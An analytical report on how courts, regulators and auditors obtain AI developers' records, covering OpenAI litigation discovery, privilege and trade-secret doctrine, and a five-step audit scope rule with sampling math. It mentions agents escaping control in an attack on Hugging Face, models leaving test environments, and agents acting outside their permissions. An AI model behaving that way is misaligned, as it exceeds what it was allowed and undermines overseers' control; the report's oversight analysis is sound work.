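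An OpenAI spokesperson called the accusations "blatantly false" and accused The New York Times of trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case, according to *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in August the company told the court it had neither violated a preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search. In May it had told the publishers that the 78 million conversations had been available to them since April 2025, on a computer set up for inspecting training data. Much of Monaco's testimony is blacked out in the public copy of the publishers' motion, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right.

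The publishers want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs contain, or would have contained, substantial regurgitation. They also want her to tell the jury about that finding and to make OpenAI pay their costs. The finding would hurt OpenAI far more than paying the costs, because it would settle much of the dispute over ChatGPT's answers.

A judge weighing how burdensome a production order would be has to rely heavily on the developer's description of its own systems. Wang and the publishers spent more than eight months creating a sample on the understanding that OpenAI could not search the logs directly. The publishers could test that understanding only by questioning someone from the company under oath.

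### Reading training data in a controlled room

In September 2024, OpenAI proposed what the lawyers called a sandbox, a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts could examine its training data on laptops that OpenAI supplied. The court approved the arrangement, and OpenAI did not send the publishers the data.

The publishers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in their first week in the room and said that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches in progress. In November they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

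Lawyers have long used similar rooms to inspect source code. The federal court for northern California publishes a model protective order for cases with highly sensitive information. Its arrangement resembles the clean room that Gomez and colleagues describe, except that the other side's approved lawyers and experts can request paper copies of limited portions of the code. They must reasonably need the copies for court papers or testimony, and can't request them just to read the code on paper. The code's owner may watch the inspection, but only to make sure that nobody records or copies the code.

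These rules suit source code because an expert can often find the few pages that matter and ask for those. Training data is far larger, and the expert often has to count how many times something appears in it. That takes good search software and days of uninterrupted computing. As with an Illinois audit, the inspection agreement should settle who provides these and who may interrupt a search. If the developer breaks the agreement, a litigant can go back to the judge, as the publishers did within weeks.

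### Internal tests and executives' papers

Some records in the copyright cases resemble safety evaluations. According to the publishers, OpenAI's Project Giraffe began in May 2022 and tested how much the company's models regurgitated copyrighted text. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases, describes the project as an effort to build guardrails against regurgitation. The publishers wanted the results to show what the models did and what OpenAI knew.

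The name "Giraffe" first appeared in June 2024, in a list of search terms that OpenAI attached to an email. The publishers asked about particular datasets in February 2025 and asked the court for them that June. In January 2026 they questioned Monaco under Rule 30(b)(6), which requires a company to choose and prepare a witness to testify on its behalf. Wang found him insufficiently prepared and ordered another three and a half hours of testimony, which he gave in April 2026, nearly two years after OpenAI's email.

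OpenAI had argued that Giraffe was designed to answer a different question from the publishers', though it accepted that the two questions were closely related. A test designed for a slightly different question may still be the best evidence available. A developer could also make OpenAI's argument about almost any internal safety test, since engineers don't design tests around future lawsuits. The two years also show how hard it is to describe a record with "reasonable particularity" when only the other side knows its name.

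In January 2026 Wang largely rejected a series of requests to expand discovery, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*. She also declined to order OpenAI to hand over evaluations from after the lawsuits began or to list those it was withholding as privileged, but she left the publishers free to ask again.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman led to the disclosure of executives' papers. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accused them of abandoning its non-profit mission. The founders' intentions were therefore relevant, and discovery produced Brockman's private journal, with 2017 entries about whether OpenAI should become a for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo to the company's independent directors accusing Altman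 of a consistent pattern of lying.

OpenAI won because Musk had sued too late, but some of the evidence from his case reached the plaintiffs in the copyright litigation. ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that those plaintiffs sought two of Sutskever's memos, and that Wang gave them portions of Brockman's journal and the testimony of four witnesses, including Altman and Brockman. OpenAI handed over the transcripts without the exhibits the witnesses had discussed. Wang rebuked OpenAI and threatened a sanction of $100 a day, which would put little pressure on the company unless a more serious sanction followed.

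These papers are mainly about control of the company and the honesty of its managers. They may help an outsider judge whether directors could trust what Altman told them, including about safety. They contain little about how any particular model behaved in a test, because Musk's claims did not depend on that.

### Safety records in injury suits

Injury claims involve records closer to those a safety auditor would want. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of the model, GPT-4o, into a week to launch it before a Google product. They claim that ChatGPT was defective and that OpenAI was negligent.

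To prove this, the plaintiffs need records from before the release. A test schedule could show whether OpenAI cut the testing short. Staff messages could show whether anybody objected, and earlier test results could show whether OpenAI knew that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. If OpenAI argues in its defence that its testing was reasonable, it will find it hard to claim that the tests are irrelevant.

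California's rules for state courts allow somewhat broader requests than Rule 26. A party may request material that concerns the subject matter of the lawsuit if it is admissible or seems reasonably likely to lead to admissible evidence. A judge must limit a request if its burden clearly outweighs the likelihood of finding such evidence. The Raines could therefore ask for tests of how earlier models handled suicidal users, even though Adam used a later one. They would have more trouble getting tests of whether GPT-4o could help make a biological weapon.

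The details made public early in the case came from the two sides' court papers, not from a production order. The parents had their son's conversations with ChatGPT and quoted them in the complaint. They also alleged that OpenAI's system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. In November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility, said the son had misused ChatGPT, and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

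Discovery can also require plaintiffs to hand over private material. OpenAI asked the family for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial and for videos, photographs and eulogies. A company may have a legitimate reason to look for other causes of a death, but a grieving family that expects such requests may decide not to sue.

### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

The state attorneys general suing OpenAI filed their cases in autumn 2026. A case that new is normally still at the stage of disputes over the complaint or first requests for documents, and a contested production order usually comes later. For example, the copyright plaintiffs served their first requests in February 2024 and obtained the order for 20 million logs in November 2025.

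How much a lawsuit can reveal about the attack will depend on the plaintiff's claims. An attorney general who alleges that OpenAI misled consumers about its safeguards can ask for tests and alerts that contradicted the company's public statements. A company suing over damage to its network would have a good case for obtaining the agents' transcripts and staff messages about the warning signs since May. If it accused OpenAI only of responding too slowly once the attack began, the judge might order OpenAI to produce the messages from July but not the training records.

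Cost will limit who can bring these cases. The New York Times has spent more than $28 million on its legal fight with AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times. A plaintiff with less money may have to accept a smaller sample of records or an early settlement, and a settlement normally ends discovery. The Los Angeles Times also reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of training on pirated books. A settlement may give plaintiffs the money they want, but it can prevent the public from learning what the developer's staff knew.

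A court order that requires a developer to produce records to someone else does not give an auditor a right to see them. The auditor is not a party to the case, and a protective order usually bars the recipients from sharing the records with it. The auditor can read the public court file and, like a journalist, ask the judge to unseal documents that the parties used in their arguments. Such a request would not normally help with most of the documents, which the lawyers exchange but never file with the court.

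## Trade secrets, privilege and other grounds for withholding

Companies have a reason to involve lawyers early when a safety problem arises, because privilege can keep a record from every outsider, while trade secrecy usually only limits who may read it.

### Trade secrets

American courts do not recognise an absolute privilege for trade secrets. Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge, for good cause, order that a trade secret or other confidential commercial information "not be revealed or be revealed only in a specified way". In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), the Supreme Court noted that judges rarely forbid disclosure altogether and more often limit it to certain people, such as the other side's lawyers.

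A developer that wants this protection must show that the information is confidential and that disclosure would cause a specific harm. Judges expect evidence, typically a sworn statement from an employee who can explain how a competitor would use the material. The other side must then show that the record is relevant and that it needs it to argue its case. If both sides succeed, the developer usually has to produce the record under a protective order.

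Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret must be valuable, secret, and hard for others who could profit from it to discover by proper means. An unpublished method of testing a model's hacking ability could meet this definition, since a team may have spent months developing it and a rival who saw it could copy it in a week. The design of a safeguard, such as the settings of a filter that blocks weapons advice, could qualify for the same reason.

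Suppose the test shows that a model left its test environment in 3 runs out of 100. The developer might lose customers if that figure were published, but a rival can't build anything with it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court explained that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. By the Court's reasoning, a company that loses sales because people learn of its product's harmful side effects has not lost a trade secret.

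Some bad results are harder to classify. If a developer spent a year learning that a safeguard fails, that finding could save a rival a year of the same work, and some courts treat such "negative" know-how as a trade secret. The developer could still disclose how often the model escaped while withholding the technique it had tried.

In *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a risk of embarrassment or further lawsuits does not by itself justify sealing records attached to a motion that could decide the case.

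Judges seldom apply these tests document by document. The two sides commonly agree on a protective order at the start, and each then marks its own papers "confidential" or "attorneys' eyes only". An opponent can challenge a marking, but in a case with a million documents it will challenge only a few, and the rest stay restricted whether or not they contain a secret.

Trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse a regulator. The FTC Act restricts what the FTC may do with commercial secrets once it has them, and Article 78 of the EU AI Act places similar restrictions on the European Commission.

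### Incident reports and lawyers

Lawyer-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. American law also protects work product, material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. An opponent can obtain the factual parts of work product if it has a substantial need for them and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship, but it can almost never obtain the lawyers' opinions.

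The best-known ruling on a technical incident report followed a 2019 data breach at Capital One, a US bank, that exposed information about some 106 million people. The bank hired a law firm the day after it confirmed the breach, and the firm hired Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to investigate and report to the lawyers. Customers who sued the bank asked for Mandiant's report, and in June 2020 a federal judge in Virginia upheld an order requiring the bank to hand it over, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020).

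The judge asked whether Mandiant would have written substantially the same report if nobody had expected a lawsuit. Capital One failed to show that the report would have been substantially different. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for identical services, and it first paid for the investigation from a budget for "business critical" expenses, then later reclassified the cost as legal. It also gave the report to its regulators, its outside auditor and about 50 employees outside the legal department. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* describes the ruling as one of several in which courts have scrutinized claims that such reports are protected.

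Lawyers can more easily shield an investigation from disclosure when its main purpose is legal advice. FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, and its board each hired a law firm after federal prosecutors linked the company to a bribery scheme. Shareholders sued and sought everything from both investigations. A trial judge ordered the company to hand it over, partly because the company had used the findings for business decisions. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, vacated the order in *In re FirstEnergy Corp* (2025). It held that the company had sought legal advice and that its later use of that advice did not matter. The court has since refused to rehear the case, according to Cahill's *Sixth Circuit Strengthens Privilege and Work Product Protections for Internal Investigation Materials*.

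After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, a developer has to find out how its agents escaped to prevent another escape, so a report on that question resembles Mandiant's. It also needs to know whether it broke computer-crime law, and an analysis of that question resembles the work of FirstEnergy's lawyers. The developer could commission the two separately and withhold only the legal analysis, but a single report that mixes them would invite a page-by-page dispute over what it could withhold.

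Reporting duties should further weaken work-product claims. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to report serious incidents, and Illinois developers will have to follow their published procedures for responding to critical incidents. A developer can hardly claim that it wrote a report only because of litigation if a law or its own framework required the report.

Privilege also leaves the underlying facts open to discovery. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), its main ruling on corporate investigations, that a company cannot conceal a fact by telling it to its lawyer. An opponent can still get the agents' transcripts, the alerts and the date a manager read them, but without the lawyers' report it has to repeat the investigation.

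A court may treat a safety review as legal advice, which lets the company withhold it. In *Greer v. County of San Diego* (2025), the Ninth Circuit majority let the county withhold its sheriff's department's reports on critical incidents in full. The dissenting judge objected that some of the reports didn't show that a lawyer had attended or said anything, and that they contained information that was already public. The ruling binds federal trial courts in San Francisco, so OpenAI or Anthropic could cite it there if its lawyers had taken part in a safety review.

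Sullivan & Cromwell responded to the Capital One ruling by suggesting that companies consider whether they need a written report, and limit the circulation of any report outside the legal department. That may help a client in court, but in an AI company it could also keep engineers from reading why a safeguard failed while they are building its replacement.

Privilege is narrower under European law. In *AM & S* (1982) and *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice limited privilege in the Commission's competition investigations to communications made for the client's defence with independent lawyers qualified in Europe, which excludes in-house lawyers. If the courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, the Commission could demand messages between an engineer and OpenAI's in-house lawyers that an American litigant could not get.

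### Messages about deleted datasets

The copyright cases against OpenAI show how privilege can hide the reasons for a decision even when the decision is known. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis. The company turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022. In March 2024 its lawyers told the authors suing the company that it had deleted them "due to their non-use". When the authors pursued this explanation, OpenAI withdrew it and said it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons for the deletion.

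In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over its in-house lawyers' communications about the deletion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). She found that OpenAI had waived its privilege by disclosing "non-use" as a reason, by repeatedly changing its position, and by denying that it had infringed copyright wilfully. In her view, that denial amounted to a claim of good faith, which the authors suing OpenAI were entitled to test against the messages.

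Stein (2026) set the order aside on 6 February in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. He ruled that OpenAI had not waived privilege by using the phrase "non-use", because the phrase revealed no legal advice. He found that OpenAI had worded a later claim badly and had improperly told a witness not to answer a question about non-privileged facts, but that it had consistently claimed privilege for its communications with lawyers. At a hearing three weeks earlier, Stein had said that the company's wavering was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026).

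Stein also distinguished between denying wilfulness and claiming good faith as a defence. The authors have to prove that OpenAI infringed wilfully, and the company may dispute their evidence without disclosing its lawyers' files. It would lose the protection for those files if, for example, its employees testified that they had believed their conduct was lawful. OpenAI had told the court that it would not offer a good-faith defence.

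The authors had also relied on the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications meant to further a crime or fraud. Wang read a sample of the messages privately and found that the exception did not apply, because any discussion of deleting the books must have come after the alleged piracy, and Stein agreed with her finding.

A developer that consulted its lawyers before deleting a saved model could make the same arguments. An opponent might learn when the developer deleted the model and who took part in the decision, as the authors did about the datasets, but not what the lawyers advised.

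The Illinois Act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could cause developers more trouble. A developer that relied on it would put its state of mind at issue. A judge who followed Stein's reasoning could then order the developer to disclose what its lawyers had said about the statement.

### Showing a privileged record to an auditor or regulator

A company that shows a privileged record to an outsider may waive the privilege, which lets later opponents demand the record too. *USA v. Deloitte LLP* (Sentelle, 2010) considered whether showing a record to an auditor has this effect. Dow Chemical was in a tax dispute with the US government over two partnerships. Its auditor, Deloitte, had refused to give Dow's accounts an unqualified opinion unless it saw Dow's legal analysis of the partnerships. The government then demanded that analysis from Deloitte.

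The federal appeals court in Washington held that Dow had not waived work-product protection by giving material to its auditor, Deloitte. A company loses that protection if it gives the material to an adversary or to someone likely to pass it to one. Deloitte was not Dow's adversary in the tax dispute, and its professional code barred it from disclosing a client's confidential information without consent. The Sixth Circuit applied the same reasoning in finding that FirstEnergy had not lost the protection by sharing documents with its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers.

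The Deloitte ruling does not protect lawyer-client communications, because a company generally waives attorney-client privilege by voluntarily showing them to any outsider. If a lawyer wrote a memo on whether releasing a model was lawful, when nobody expected a lawsuit, the developer would probably lose the privilege by giving the memo to an auditor.

Companies have also asked courts to let them share privileged records with the government while withholding them from everyone else. Nearly every federal appeals court that has considered this idea, known as selective waiver, has rejected it, though the Eighth Circuit accepted it in 1978. The Ninth Circuit rejected it in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), which concerned a lawyer's documents from a long dispute over the rights to Superman. The documents had gone to prosecutors under a grand jury subpoena, and the court held that handing them over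 was voluntary and waived the privilege against everybody, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (2012). The court would not create a new privilege that Congress had not adopted, as Willamette Law Online's *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) explains.

The table gives the usual results in American federal courts.

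| Who receives the record | Lawyer-client privilege | Work product |
|---|---|---|
| An independent auditor with a firm duty of confidentiality | Lost, if the company shares it voluntarily | Kept |
| An auditor that belongs to a likely opponent | Lost, if the company shares it voluntarily | Lost, as when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave documents to a Defense Department audit agency |
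| A government investigator, with the company's agreement | Lost against everyone, except in the Eighth Circuit | Usually lost |
| A government investigator, after a court has overruled the company's objection | Normally kept against others | Normally kept against others |

The *Deloitte* ruling may apply less readily to AI auditors than to accounting firms. AI auditors have no common professional code that binds them to secrecy, so a developer would have to rely on a contract. The court required a strong and largely unqualified promise of confidentiality, and noted that a promise to keep material confidential "to the extent possible" had been insufficient in an earlier case. The Illinois Act lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on their auditors, which should help them meet that standard.

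A litigant could still argue that an Illinois auditor is a channel to an adversary, because the attorney general receives a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The developer could reply, as Sentelle did to a similar argument, that an auditor can report its conclusions without repeating the legal analysis it read. The developer could also argue that it disclosed nothing voluntarily, because the Act compels it to grant access. No court has considered these arguments.

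An auditor's own opinions have less protection. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to create a privilege for accountants' working papers, because an independent auditor owes its ultimate duty to investors and the public. For the same reason, an AI auditor's notes on a developer's weak controls could probably be subpoenaed.

A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to give the auditor finished documents, withhold drafts where possible and keep interviews short. Sentelle worried that finding waiver in Dow's case could discourage companies from seeking legal advice and being candid with auditors. But he pointed out that auditors can practically compel disclosure by refusing to issue an unqualified opinion. AI auditors have less leverage because no bank or stock exchange yet requires a clean AI safety audit.

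### A privilege for self-criticism

Some companies have argued that honest self-criticism should be privileged even if no lawyer took part. Courts that accept this "self-critical analysis" privilege usually require that the company was examining itself, that the public has a strong interest in such examinations continuing, that disclosure would discourage them, and that the company expected the document to stay confidential. On its face, a developer's internal review of a safety incident fits these requirements fairly well.

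Few courts have accepted that the self-critical analysis privilege protects safety reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), which arose from an injury on a ship, the Ninth Circuit ordered production of a safety committee's minutes. It held that, even if the privilege existed, it would not cover voluntary routine safety reviews. The court reasoned that companies have other reasons to prevent accidents, so they are unlikely to stop reviewing safety because a litigant might read the results. In *Jewell v. Polar Tankers Inc. et al*, a shipping company claimed the privilege for a report written after an accident. The court said that neither the Supreme Court nor the Ninth Circuit recognises it.

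American Airlines, however, used the self-critical analysis privilege to keep consultants' safety reports from former employees who claimed that the airline had forced them to retire because of their age (Foley & Lardner, *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?*). In another case, the owner of a polluted site could withhold reports that looked back critically on its past conduct (Environmental Law Reporter, 1995).

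Neither exception would help much with a developer's pre-release tests. Those tests assess future risks, and developers need them to decide whether to release the model. A report written after an incident has a better claim to the privilege, but the Ninth Circuit's position makes that claim weak in California's federal courts. The privilege is weaker still against regulators. In *FTC v. TRW* (1980), the D.C. Circuit refused to apply it to a government demand.

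### Changing the law on waiver

The simplest remedy would be a statute that lets developers show privileged records to an auditor or regulator without waiving the privilege against anyone else. Congress already lets banks give privileged material to their federal supervisors without losing protection in later lawsuits. A 2006 draft of Federal Rule of Evidence 502 included a broader version, covering disclosures to federal investigators generally, but it was dropped after opposition. The rule that Congress enacted in 2008 lets a federal judge order that disclosure in a pending case does not waive privilege in other proceedings. It gives no such protection to a developer that shows a privileged memo to a private auditor when there is no lawsuit.

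Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, analyses that hospitals prepare for specialised safety organisations are privileged, but the original medical records remain available. Under a similar law for AI, plaintiffs could still obtain transcripts and alerts, but not the developer's explanation of them to its auditor.

A waiver rule like the banks' takes nothing from plaintiffs that they could have obtained before the audit, since the memo was already privileged. But a new privilege for safety analyses would take away some of their best evidence, including reports that courts following the reasoning in *Capital One* would now order disclosed. Its supporters would have to show that it produced enough additional candour to justify that loss. The *Dowling* court's point about routine reviews suggests that developers would do much of the analysis even without the privilege.

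### Personal data, national security and contracts

Personal data usually affects the form in which an outsider receives a record. OpenAI, for example, still had to produce the 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with personal details removed. Foreign privacy laws do not necessarily prevent disclosure either. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that an American court can order disclosure even when a foreign law forbids it, though the judge should take the other country's interests into account.

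National security law can block access completely. A developer that tests a model with classified information cannot lawfully show the results to an auditor who lacks clearance. In a lawsuit, the US government can also claim the state secrets privilege, which belongs to the government, not the company. The head of the responsible department must make the claim after personally considering the matter.

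The Supreme Court defined the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber had crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians who died asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Court allowed the government to withhold it without a judge reading it first. Decades later the families obtained a declassified copy, which described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment. They accused the government of deceiving the Court but lost in 2005, when an appeals court found that the original privilege claim could reasonably have referred to the workings of the aircraft itself.

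A private confidentiality agreement does not excuse anyone from complying with a valid subpoena or production order, and many such agreements only require the recipient to give notice before complying. Such an agreement can still obstruct an auditor who has only a contractual right of access. A developer that has promised to keep a testing company's methods secret can plausibly tell the auditor that it isn't free to share them. In Illinois, the statutory duty to grant access should prevail over a private promise, but the Act does not say so expressly.

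Employees' contracts can also restrict what auditors see. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't mention auditors, so an engineer who gives an auditor a document without permission takes a greater risk than one who sends the same document to the attorney general.

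### After the government has the record

The federal Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that companies supply. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information can be confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private and provides it under an assurance of privacy. The Court rejected an older test that required substantial competitive harm. A test result such as 3 escapes in 100 runs could therefore stay out of public view once an agency has it, even though it is not a trade secret. To withhold it, the agency must still reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects.

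The FTC Act separately exempts from public disclosure any material that the agency obtains through compulsory process in an investigation, or that a company provides voluntarily instead. Journalists therefore cannot obtain the transcripts that OpenAI gives the FTC. The FTC may still share them with Congress and, under certain conditions, with other law enforcement agencies.

Illinois exempts critical incident reports, summaries of internal-use assessments and unredacted audit reports from its public-records law. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency may send incident reports to lawmakers, the governor and the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The exemptions apply only to public-records requests, so they do not stop a plaintiff from asking a judge to order the developer to produce its own copy.

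The Constitution limits what governments may do with the trade secrets they receive. Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get its pesticides registered, and objected when a new law let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets in the data were property, which the government may not take for public use without just compensation.

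The result depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed it for trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the law changed in 1978, because it knew the new terms and chose to seek registration anyway. It also had no claim for data it submitted before 1972, when the law contained no such guarantee. Where there was a taking, Monsanto could get money but not an order to keep the data secret.

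A legislature that plans to publish AI developers' safety data has a stronger position if it announces this before they submit the data, but advance notice may not always be enough. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to submit their ingredient lists and allowed the state to publish them. The companies knew this in advance, but the judges did not accept that the state could make them give up valuable secrets merely for permission to sell a lawful product there. A rule limited to test results would be easier to defend than one that exposed a safeguard's design.

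Compensation and penalties cannot restore secrecy after a leak. Federal officials who disclose trade secrets without authority can go to prison, but many leaks are accidents. During Apple's patent litigation with Samsung, Samsung's outside law firm failed to remove confidential licence terms from an expert's report and made the report available to Samsung employees. In August 2025 the federal judiciary announced extra protection for sensitive court documents after sophisticated attacks on its electronic filing system. A developer can therefore reasonably worry about handing over an exploit or a safeguard's design, even if it trusts the people asking.

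### Overused secrecy and insecure auditors

Companies tend to claim too much secrecy when doing so is easy. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of the notices companies filed for new chemicals contained some information they called confidential. Congress tightened the rules in 2016 by requiring companies to justify most claims and making many claims expire after ten years unless renewed. The law also limits companies' ability to keep health and safety studies secret. OpenAI's heavy redaction of the ChatGPT logs suggests that AI companies could also withhold too much, although OpenAI said it was protecting users.

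Hurel and colleagues warn that outside access could lead to theft or accidental leaks, could help somebody reconstruct a model's capabilities, and may persist after the work has ended. They also describe a cycle in which developers restrict access because of security fears and evaluators then lack the information to do their work. Their evidence comes mainly from three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts, so it identifies plausible dangers but doesn't show how often they occur. They studied outside evaluators' access to models and excluded regulators, so their findings are less useful for deciding whether the FTC should read a release memo.

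Both concerns can be valid, but for different records. Stolen model weights could help a competitor or hostile state, while a leaked memo about a rushed release would mainly damage the company's reputation. One practical check is how the developer treats the record internally. If 50 employees can open a document on their laptops, the developer will struggle to explain why one vetted auditor cannot read it in a locked room. The comparison is imperfect, because each extra reader adds some risk and an outsider may work for several competing developers.

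A judge can resolve such doubts by reading the disputed material privately. Wang did this with a sample of OpenAI's messages, and Sentelle sent a Deloitte memorandum back to the trial judge to determine whether part of it could be disclosed. An auditor who suspects that a developer is misusing a claim of privilege or secrecy usually has no one comparable to ask.

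## How relevance and burden limits could bound a safety audit

Even when no privilege or trade secret protects a developer's records, the developer and an auditor can disagree about how many of them an audit needs. In a lawsuit, a judge would settle this by weighing relevance and proportionality under Rule 26. An Illinois auditor will have only the words "reasonably necessary" as a guide. Neither test gives an auditor a method for deciding where to start or when to stop.

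### A scope rule in five steps

The rule described here is a synthesis. No law or auditing standard contains all of it, but published research proposals support each part. For example, suppose a developer publicly claims that its agents act outside their permissions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, where a run is one agent's attempt at one task.

The auditor first states exactly which agents the claim covers, over what period, and what counts as acting outside permissions. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend turning a general question into specific signals that a reader or a program can look for. Here a signal might be a command that the agent's settings forbid, or the use of a password that nobody gave it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses a vaguer promise, to keep a safety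 case (a structured argument that a system is safe) accurate after release. The company would break this promise into controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no, such as a quarterly threat review, and the reviewer would test a random sample of them.

Next, the auditor lists the records that could confirm or refute the claim. For the permissions claim, these are the register of all runs, the permission settings, the transcripts, the monitoring alerts, the incident reports and the calculation behind the published figure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that an agent's actions may be enough to show what it can do, but deciding whether it cheated also requires knowing the instructions and constraints it worked under. Gomez and colleagues similarly pair each type of record with a test, such as comparing release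 decisions with the company's numerical limits on risk. The auditor leaves out records that could not change the conclusion. In this example, those are the model's architecture and most of its training code.

The auditor then names the relevant dates and the custodians, the people or teams who hold each record. Gomez and colleagues use organisation charts and similar documents to map who is responsible for what, so it makes sense to request these first. The infrastructure team may hold the register and transcripts, while the safety team holds the alerts. The dates would cover the quarter the claim describes, plus the weeks in which staff calculated and approved the figure. Reviews take longer when information is scattered across teams, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* suggests that the company appoint one person to coordinate requests.

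The auditor starts with summaries or samples, in line with Hurel and colleagues' principle that outsiders should receive only the data their work requires. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, or about five turns on either side of an important moment. They also recommend oversampling rare but serious categories. An auditor can oversample to look for problems, but must not count the extra transcripts as part of the random sample when estimating a rate.

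Auditors who see only summaries could be misled. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs from a test in which agents handle airline customers' requests, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made the agents' reliability look nearly 50% lower than it was. A summary could also make an agent look safer than it is.

Finally, the auditor widens the search if a stated trigger occurs. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as issues emerge, but they also recommend recording the questions and the criteria for success before anyone knows the results. An auditor can do both by agreeing on the triggers in advance. Gomez and colleagues suggest events that could justify an extra audit, including a safety incident, an unexpected gain in a model's capabilities and a release without the required approval. The table shows triggers that might suit the permissions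 claim.

| Trigger | What the auditor may then request |
|---|---|
| A confirmed violation | Every run in the same batch, the related alerts, and staff messages about the violation from the next two weeks |
| A run in the register with no transcript | The deletion record and any messages about that log |
| A serious alert that nobody opened | All alerts of the same severity from that quarter, and the list of staff on duty |
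| A change to the permission settings | The request for the change, its approval, and a new sample of later runs |

Because each trigger gives the auditor access to a defined set of records, the developer can estimate the burden before the audit begins. The auditor also doesn't have to negotiate for more access just after finding something embarrassing.

### How many transcripts to read

If agents break their permissions at a rate of p, the chance that one randomly chosen run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, the auditor sets this second figure to 5% and solves for n:

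n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The auditor needs 29,956 runs at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and 299,572 at a rate of 1 in 100,000. At two minutes per transcript, reading them would take about 1,000 hours in the first case and 10,000 in the second, which is roughly five years of full-time work for one person. Two minutes is optimistic, since many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens.

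*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) applies the same formula to audits of AI research agents, where a 99% chance of seeing at least one case requires only 90 runs at a 5% rate. The permissions audit requires many more runs because the developer has claimed a much lower rate.

An auditor who finds no violations in 29,956 runs can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Finding one to six violations would leave that claim unsettled. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a sample of this size would contain three violations on average, and it would take at least seven to make the claim implausible by the same 5% standard.

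This result is likely even for an honest developer. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, half the claimed limit, the sample would contain at least one violation about 78% of the time. An auditor who wants to be able to confirm the claim despite one violation should plan for about 47,400 runs from the start. Adding runs only after finding a violation would give the developer a second chance to pass and raise the risk of wrongly confirming the claim from 5% to about 7.6%.

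An automated screen can save most of the reading. If a program catches 80% of violations, the auditor replaces p with 0.8p and needs to screen 37,446 runs when p is 1 in 10,000. If the program flags 1% of those runs, people have to read about 375 transcripts, which takes 12 or 13 hours. Kirgis and colleagues argue that when violations are rare, people can easily weed out false alarms, so the priority is to avoid missing real cases.

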